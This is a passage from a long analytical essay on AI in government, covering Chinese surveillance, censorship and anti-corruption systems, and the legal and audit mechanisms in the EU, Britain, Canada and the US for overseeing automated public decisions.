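Policing data can also be biased. Suppose two districts have equally many dissidents, but the police made 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other because they patrolled the first more. If software then divides patrols in proportion to past arrests, the next 100 arrests will probably split 60 to 40 again, which seems to confirm that the software was right. People in the first district could protest with some chance of success in a democracy, but protest is riskier in an autocracy, and officials who share the software's bias are unlikely to notice it.

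Farrell later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims". The contrast with democracies is also easy to overstate, since Australia took about five years to stop Robodebt. Still, the argument helps show where the two sides disagree. Harari's case is strongest for data that people cannot easily falsify, such as a face or a satellite image, while Farrell and colleagues' case is strongest for data that people produce while worrying about who will read it.

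### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied the first kind of data. They collected records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news events. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 between public security agencies, such as the police, and facial-recognition firms. They compared each prefecture (the level of government below a province) with itself over time.

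Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. But something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases.

The economists therefore used the weather to find unrest with a cause unrelated to officials' plans. Storms make it harder to protest, for example, and extreme weather can cause hardship that leads to protests. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. When the economists used only the unrest that these predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

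It was harder to find out whether the technology worked, because troubled places buy more of it. Beraja and colleagues asked whether weather that usually brings unrest brings less of it where the police already have more AI. Their basic estimate was roughly

effect of weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI,

where police AI is the number of standard deviations above the average. In a prefecture with average police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest-prone weather increases unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In one with a standard deviation more AI, the increase is 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had bought more cameras along with the AI, the reduction was more than half.

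The 0.23 estimate is not very precise. It is significant at the 10% level in the basic version and at the 5% level with all the controls. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments. Past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' promotion chances did not seem to explain it either. But the technology was not randomly assigned, and police forces that buy it may also change their methods in other ways.

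Fear might explain some of the effect. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that people censor themselves if they believe the state might be watching, however badly its software works. However, *AI-tocracy* found that cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest, even though people can see a camera more easily than the software behind it. This result counts against the simplest version of the fear explanation.

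The purchases also helped the industry. Firms that won a first police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years (a 49% increase), including some for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues conclude that the regime and its AI firms strengthen each other, though they do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

This is good evidence that the state's reach has grown, but not that Beijing is better informed. The central government can learn from a protest that something has gone wrong in a place whose officials may be hiding it. If facial recognition stops the protest without resolving the grievance, Beijing loses that signal. The contracts in the study came from prefectures, whose leaders may be content for Beijing to know less.

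### How repression spoils the data

Software that censors text needs examples of what people write when they are angry. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression removes those examples, a problem Yang calls the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract quoted in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). People stop saying what they learn is dangerous, so the posts used to train a model contain little open dissent. The model then performs worst in a crisis, when people start to speak more freely.

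Yang tested whether repression makes censorship AI less accurate, using 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a model that a Chinese company had used to score political sensitivity. The model was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. Farrell reports that training on more censored posts made almost no difference, but that adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly. A regime's censorship may therefore depend on people speaking freely on foreign platforms.

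Foreign posts are an imperfect substitute because the coded language on Weibo may not resemble anything on Western platforms (Carnegie Endowment commentary, 2026). People also change how they express dissent. In November 2022, Chinese protesters against covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words to detect.

Yang's experiment predates current language models, which learn from text from around the world. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reports in *The Party's AI* (2025) that the Chinese Communist Party now uses such models to automate censorship and improve surveillance. Yang maintains that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem. But the Twitter result suggests that different data can help a good deal, and a model trained on uncensored Chinese text may already be able to recognize dissent.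 Finding out how much of the problem remains would require repeating the experiment with a current model.

Language models can also bring propaganda back to the government that produced it. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of 6,051 prompts about 37 countries. According to Fortune (2026), several American models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably when asked in those countries' main languages than in English. An official who asks such a model whether a policy is popular might therefore get the government's own publicity in reply. This resembles the loop that Farrell and colleagues predicted, although the test measured models' answers, not officials' decisions.

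Chinese models may have a further blind spot. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared how models judged morally ambiguous situations. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, differed most from Western models on Mandarin prompts about institutional issues such as corruption. The result is exploratory but worth following up because China's anti-corruption drive already uses tools like DeepSeek (Kam, 2025, *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*).

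### The anti-corruption system that officials switched off

A ruler can also use the software to monitor officials. In early 2019, Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post described one attempt in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the party's internal discipline bodies had built Zero Trust to compare more than 150 government databases. If an official's relative suddenly bought a car or bid for a public contract, the system estimated the chance of corruption and alerted investigators when that chance was high enough. It could also check satellite images to see whether a village had built the road it had received money for.

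Researchers on the project said that Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Its developers had limited it to 30 mostly poor and remote counties and cities to avoid widespread resistance from officials. Even so, Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county had switched it off. One researcher suggested that they "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology".

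Zhang Yi, a discipline official in Ningxiang, confirmed that his agency still used the system and was "under enormous pressure". But the claims about the shutdowns and the reason for them come from unnamed researchers, who might prefer to blame the users rather than their own software. The local governments did not comment. A version in The Star (2019) opens with the same text, so it is not independent confirmation.

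The suggestion that Zero Trust was "too efficient" is doubtful even on the report's own figures. The party had disciplined more than 1.4 million people across China since 2012, and the 30 places using Zero Trust made up about 1% of the country's administrative area. One percent of 1.4 million is 14,000, well above the 8,721 people the system caught. This comparison is rough, because remote counties may have fewer officials and the system may not have run everywhere from the start, but it provides no evidence that the software caught more people than ordinary investigators would have.

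Officials also had legitimate reasons to object. Zero Trust could not produce good explanations for its conclusions, and no law authorised a computer to search the protected databases.

Whatever the reason, the places under surveillance could apparently end it, and their officials also controlled much of the data. A discipline official in Xiushui county said no officials were willing to hand data over, though they usually did so "with a bit of pressure". The party had the same problem as the Senegalese tax chief whose inspectors favoured their own cases, because its tool for commanding officials needed those officials' cooperation.

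### Chinese local governments and language models

Much of the recent news about AI in Chinese local government consists of announcements. *Local governments in China adopt OpenClaw-based AI 'agent' for administrative work* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in Yixing that processes documents, helps departments coordinate and analyses public feedback. Shaoxing has installed a similar system for officials, and Huizhou has an assistant that guides residents to online services. The article does not cover how often people use these systems or how well they work, but it mentions official warnings about data leaks and unauthorised access.

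Other projects are at an even earlier stage. People's Daily's *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (2026) reports that an AI agent for a Shanghai subdistrict was previewed at a 2026 conference. National guidelines released on 2 December set goals for 2030, according to Xinhua's *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI* (2026).

Yixing's analysis of public feedback could help with the information problem, because a model can process every complaint. But a city government that configures the model and writes the reports to its superiors can still leave out complaints about itself.

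There is more evidence of use in Hefei, a provincial capital where a language model checks public tenders. According to officials' figures in *AI sparks regulatory revolution in bidding in east China province* (People's Daily), the model has examined about 36,000 tender documents since the start of 2025 and flagged 3,264 questionable clauses. Its alerts have helped authorities solve 324 cases of collusion between bidders. In one sewer project, two supposedly independent bids shared 456 passages, 101 images and 44 typing errors.

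Human experts later reviewed 657 of the projects and unanimously accepted the model's findings in 91%, leaving about 58 where at least one expert disagreed. The figures do not show how much collusion the model missed or how many of the 324 cases investigators would have found anyway. Bidders will also adapt, since they can use their own language model to reword a copied bid.

The software also led investigators in Zhejiang province to an administrator of state assets, whom they detained in January 2025 after it flagged several tenders, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. State television said the administrator had taken bribes from bidders to pay off members of review committees.

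Eight national departments now want this kind of software in use nationwide by the end of 2027. It may survive where Zero Trust struggled, because it reads documents that bidders already have to submit, saves officials work and doesn't check their families' bank accounts. For the same reasons, it gives Beijing much less information about its officials.

### Watching citizens and watching officials

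*AI-tocracy* and Yang's experiment concern the state's reach over citizens, while Zero Trust and the Zhejiang case concern its command over officials. Hefei's model contributes to both because it checks private bidders and the officials who write tenders. A state that succeeds at one may still fail at the other, partly because dissidents are much rarer than corrupt officials.

Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. The table compares this with a case in which the same system scans a million officials, 2% of whom are corrupt (an invented figure).

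| | Threats among citizens | Corruption among officials |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 10 | 20,000 |
| Real cases flagged | about 10 | 19,800 |
| Innocent people flagged | about 10,000 | 9,800 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.1% | 67% |

A ruler searching for unknown opponents would mostly flag innocent people. This is consistent with the results on facial recognition, because Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people the state already suspects. In a search for corrupt officials, who also leave records in banks and land registries, a much smaller share of the people flagged would be innocent. But officials are better able than citizens to withhold the data or have the system switched off.

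Rulers also need officials to act on what the software finds. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that the people who enforce a regime's orders can shirk, defect or disobey. The same dependence on cooperation limited Nixon.

Officials can also use the software for their own purposes. During the pandemic, China gave people a colour-coded health status that determined whether they could travel. In 2022, after a corruption scandal led to a run on rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest. The codes had greatly extended the state's reach over citizens, but they also gave local officials a new way to silence complaints, which made it harder for Beijing to know what those officials were doing.

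## Can courts, legislatures and auditors keep pace?

The Chinese bank depositors whose health codes turned red needed to find out who had changed the codes and why, and to get somebody to change them back. People in a democracy need much the same when a decision about them is automated. A claimant who loses carer's allowance needs notice that software was involved and reasons specific enough to dispute. The department must record the data and the version of the software it used. The claimant also needs an appeal to somebody who can reach a different decision, and an official or court must be able to stop the system if a fault in it affects other people.

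These requirements depend on one another. A record is needed to check whether the stated reasons are true. If no one has the power to stop the system, a successful appeal helps only the person who brings it, as happened under Robodebt.

### What the law promises

Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to governments, because a legislature can use it to permit automated tax or benefit decisions.

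An agency could try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an official click "approve", but the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank would have been unable to. The same reasoning would probably cover a benefits office that nearly always follows a risk score, although the case was about lending.

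In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

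Such an explanation can be accurate but leave out a legal error. The department could truthfully have told a Robodebt recipient that she would owe less if her employer had reported lower pay, but she still would not have learned that the department was averaging her income unlawfully. People also need to know which rule the software applied.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes some systems that control access to essential public services as "high-risk" (European Commission, *AI Act*). Public bodies using these systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the use, keep logs and appoint trained people to oversee the system. People affected will be able to ask what part the system played in a decision.

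Most of this has yet to take effect. In June the EU postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for those built into products (Pala 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The original Act also gave public authorities until 2030 to make their existing systems comply, so the oldest systems may be the last to do so. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only delay the problem, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems.

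Britain has moved towards allowing more automation. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 and generally lets organisations make fully automated decisions if they inform people and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as the health records that many disability benefits rely on. The Act counts a decision as fully automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can make regulations about what that means, which gives them some control over a safeguard on their own departments.

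Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, requires a department to fill in a questionnaire before using a system to make or support an administrative decision. The answers determine which of four impact levels applies to the system. Higher levels bring stricter duties on peer review, explanation and human involvement.

In the United States, the main rule is memorandum M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, train the people who oversee them and offer an appeal. Agencies must also stop using noncompliant systems and publish any waivers with a justification, according to Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies*.

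| Rule | When it applies | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Software decides alone, or the decision-maker draws strongly on its score | In force, and people can go to court |
| EU AI Act | The system is high-risk | Main duties postponed to December 2027 |
| British data law | No meaningful human involvement | In force, and people can go to court |
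| Canadian directive | Software makes or supports an administrative decision | In force, with the Treasury Board supervising departments |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The output is a principal basis for a consequential decision | Deadline passed in April 2026, with agencies largely judging their own compliance |

### What agencies did when the deadline came

The American deadline of 3 April 2026 for managing AI risks had some effect on federal agencies. FedScoop questioned 28 of them for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn four others. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short.

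Other agencies complied less fully. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was unfinished and nobody had completed an independent review. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security were among those that had published no update.

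The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system as not high-impact, and the Energy Department did the same for two Microsoft assistants at a national laboratory. These decisions may well have been right, since a general office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about anybody's rights. But reclassifying a system also exempts it from the safeguards, and the agency that benefits makes the decision. A deal the EU reached in May partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to register a system even if they consider it exempt from the high-risk rules (De Smedt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus On AI*), so outsiders can at least see that the developer made that choice.

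Whether an AI use counts as high-impact often depends on what the official does with the output. An August 2026 memo from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, treats most AI used in hiring as not high-impact, provided an official independently reviews the evidence. If officials merely ratify the output, the use is high-impact (MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*). The distinction is sensible and close to the one in *SCHUFA*, but an agency can tell which is happening only by observing how its staff work. OPM asks an official to document the judgement for the agency's chief AI officer, whereas in Europe a court can examine it.

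#### Completed forms and missing evidence

Completed paperwork does not prove that an agency did the work it describes. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined five high-impact systems that help the IRS choose its cases. Two had no impact assessment, and the other three had been assessed under older guidance. Staff said they had checked data quality, but only one system had records of the tests. All five drew on a data warehouse whose internal web page carried a warning not to rely on it in place of the source systems for operational decisions.

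Without the missing records, the IRS could not show an outsider that the systems chose well, even if they did. But the inspector general did get the IRS to agree to finish the missing assessments by November 2026.

Public registers have similar gaps, so a system's absence from one doesn't show that the government isn't using it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that 65 of the 126 AI uses active at the IRS in June 2025 were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research (GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in the Dutch central government in 2024. Only 5% appeared in the public algorithm register, and agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. In Britain, where departments must publish records of significant algorithmic tools, a parliamentary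 committee found only 33 as of January 2025.

Language models make record-keeping harder. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a US agency does not create a federal record merely by using an AI platform. Whether a prompt or an answer counts as a record depends on how it is used, for example whether the agency relies on it in a decision. Agencies may destroy some records once a later document replaces them. Keeping every trivial query would be wasteful, but an official might ask a model to summarise a claim file, read the summary and write a refusal. If the agency then deletes the summary, a tribunal cannot check whether the summary left out the claimant's best evidence.

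#### Rules that an agency can waive

Few agencies have used waivers under M-25-21. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived independent review of a document search tool. The Department of Homeland Security has since given itself a much broader waiver power. Its 2026 policy still bans improper large-scale monitoring of individuals with AI, but lets its chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including the bans (FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026)).

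A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that it requires no independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or end date. Waivers are useful when a rule fits a case badly, but the person who can lift this restriction works for the department it restricts. This gives the department's leaders more control over what their staff may do with AI, but weakens accountability.

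### Could AI make the state easier to scrutinise?

So far, the new tools have gone to agencies, while overseers have more documents to read. The law scholar Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could help both. Caputo describes a "capability-accountability trap" that began in 1887, when the United States created its first modern regulator, for the railways. Like Weber, Caputo starts from the problem that governments need experts whose work outsiders cannot easily follow. Courts therefore check whether an agency used the right procedure, but over time the procedures also become too complicated to follow.

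The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number in the American standard for fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble to the rule. An official who spent one minute on each comment would need about 11,700 hours to read them all, or more than five years of full-time work.

Caputo proposes making the state more "scrutable", meaning easier for outsiders to understand, including its reasons and who is responsible. This is roughly the reverse of Scott's legibility. A language model could group the comments by the objections they raise, let a congressional aide ask which assumptions a cost estimate depends on, or tell a claimant what evidence was missing. A court-ordered correction to a shared system would also apply to every later case, unlike a correction to one human adjudicator.

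Caputo expects AI to help most with high-volume decisions that have fairly clear criteria, such as benefit claims. Where a decision depends on values, such as how to weigh privacy against security, AI should set out the options and leave the choice to democratic institutions. Otherwise officials could present a political choice as a technical result.

#### Three changes to the law

The first change would be a "Model and System Dossier", which would extend the official record of a decision to include the software. It would cover the system's purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses, later changes and supplier restrictions, and name the people responsible. M-25-21 already calls for some of this. If administrative law required the dossier, people could challenge a decision in court on the grounds that its dossier was inadequate.

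Updating a model can change who gets a benefit even when the written rule stays the same. Caputo would require notice and an explanation when an update materially affects outcomes, reasoning or particular groups. The overall approval rate is not enough to detect these changes. Suppose a system approves 70,000 of 100,000 claims. After an update, it refuses 3,000 claims it would have approved and approves 3,000 it would have refused. The approval rate is still 70%, but 6,000 decisions have changed. An agency can find them by running both versions on the same files.

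Finally, courts would practise "deference to audit". A judge would ask whether the agency had tested its model against set standards and had an independent body verify the results, rather than try to decide whether the model was right. If the agency had done both, the court would presume that the technical part of the decision was reasonable, though a challenger could still win by proving a specific flaw.

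This suits judges' strengths, but it also shifts the burden of proof to the claimant. If the audit missed an error that affects a small group, a member of that group would have to prove the error, probably using a dossier the agency wrote. The presumption would be safer if the audit had to report errors for unusual cases separately and the claimant could have the system rerun on altered facts.

#### When to delegate at all

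In the earlier paper on delegating AI governance to AI systems, Caputo draws five lessons from administrative law. First, delegates can be both capable and controlled, although there is a trade-off. Second, a delegation should have a specific purpose, and some decisions should stay with people. Third, requiring delegates to follow procedures, such as giving their true reasons, can partly make up for overseers' lack of expertise. Fourth, public participation improves decisions and makes them more legitimate. Fifth, relying on someone with more expertise is not always a mistake.

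The paper is about tasks such as setting the threshold at which a company must evaluate a dangerous model. An AI system might propose the threshold, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. The lessons carry over to benefits fairly well because they came from government agencies. A legislature could let software calculate a carer's average earnings, for example, but reserve any finding of fraud for an official. But Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and the lessons are general principles that do not specify how accurate a system must be before a legislature lets it take over.

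### Do overseers get the same tools and data?

An AI assistant that can query an agency's records helps Congress only if Congress can get the records. GAO spent 18 months trying to find out which systems DOGE's teams could use at six agencies and how the agencies protected the data. Its report, *DOGE* (2026), concluded that Congress and the public lacked assurance that the data had been safe.

Four agencies disclosed that DOGE staff had access to more than 23 systems, but did not provide enough information to show how much the staff could do in them. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer GAO's requests about access. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration disputed GAO's authority, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026). Two agencies said they had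 found no security or privacy incidents involving DOGE. GAO could not verify this because the two agencies denied it access to the systems that track incidents and user activity (MeriTalk's *GAO*).

The audit covered data security, not automated decisions, and DOGE was unusually contentious. The requests also came from Democrats, who were in the minority in Congress, and a committee majority might have got more. Even so, GAO has a statutory right to this information and says it routinely obtains the same kind in other audits. The digital logs existed or should have existed, but better software for reading them would not have helped. Caputo accepts that AI cannot supply the political will to oversee an agency. The DOGE audit suggests that agencies must also face some consequence for refusing to provide information.

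Overseers are short of staff as well. By February 2026 the Pentagon had filled three of the ten posts in its responsible AI division, and a council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 (Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026)). Auditors also lack guidance. GAO found that OMB had fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges that experts identified, and one of the gaps was how to audit models that contain sensitive data (Collins (2026), in *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*).

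Caputo's test of the whole proposal is whether the resources needed for oversight grow more slowly than the complexity of what the state does. Suppose a full audit of a benefit system takes 2,000 hours and each update needs another 200. Ten updates bring the total to 4,000 hours, which is 2.4 minutes per decision if the system decides 100,000 cases and about 1.4 seconds if it decides ten million, so volume is not a problem. But if every update changes the model so much that the auditors must start again, the total rises to 22,000 hours. Governments that rent models from suppliers may face this often, and nobody has measured how much of an old audit remains valid for a new model.

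### When safeguards reduce capacity

Caputo acknowledges that the dossier could also become one more layer of paperwork. Jennifer Pahlka (2024) explains how in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*. A law may give officials sensible discretion, but each office below interprets it a little more strictly, because officials risk more blame for skipping a step than for causing a delay.

Pahlka's main example is the federal law on information security, which lists about 300 controls. Teams are supposed to choose the ones that suit their software, but managers who cannot judge which ones do require all 300. This adds months or years and takes time away from testing, which makes the software less secure.

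Pahlka expected the same to happen to the Biden administration's AI safeguards, which included public consultation, studies of effects on different groups, appeals and a right to opt out. The Postal Service has used software to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s, and it is hard to see how anyone could opt out. Consultation modelled on ordinary federal rule-making could take four years, by which time the technology would be obsolete. Safeguards also obstruct one another. Of 25 agencies that had to study racial equity, 21 reported serious problems with data, largely because privacy and paperwork laws limited what they could collect.

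Pahlka thinks competence matters more than constraints, though she does not want to abolish them. During the pandemic, none of the 5,000 people at California's unemployment department understood how its computer systems worked together, and the department had spent eleven years trying to buy a new system. This is a problem for accountability as well as capacity, because an agency cannot explain a system to a court if none of its staff understand it.

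M-25-21 has replaced the rules that Pahlka criticised, but it kept testing, impact assessments, monitoring and human intervention, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Pahlka's objection therefore still applies. The rules have not stopped adoption; agencies reported many more uses in 2025, though partly because reporting changed. Most agencies also did not enforce every requirement to the letter. They more often left fields blank, missed the deadline or reclassified a system. But Pahlka worries most that paperwork will keep officials from starting useful projects, and agencies' inventories would not list those.

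Those who want stricter limits reply that weak safeguards harm people who did not choose to take the risk. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, gives the example of a system that wrongly flags a benefit application as suspicious, delaying help while someone reviews it. He accepts that AI can speed up routine work, but wants clear rules, human oversight and enforceable accountability, including for suppliers' systems. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that agencies had been working on these practices since March 2024, so lack of time is a poor excuse.

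The two sides differ most over what should happen when an agency falls short. Pahlka would ask what prevents it from doing better and remove the obstacle. Advocates of strict limits would stop the system until it complies. The better response probably depends on who would be harmed in the meantime. If the Postal Service lacks a document about its address reader, stopping the machine would hurt everyone waiting for a letter. But if a department cannot show that its fraud software works, continuing to use it could deprive innocent people of their income.

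A legislature could exempt low-risk tools from most paperwork and impose a few duties on systems that can take away money or liberty. An agency using such a system would have to test it on real cases, keep the evidence, tell people how to appeal and give outside auditors access. The agency could choose how to meet these duties, but only somebody outside it could waive them. It would also need money for staff who understand the system. Without them, officials would probably fill in the forms and leave the testing to the supplier.
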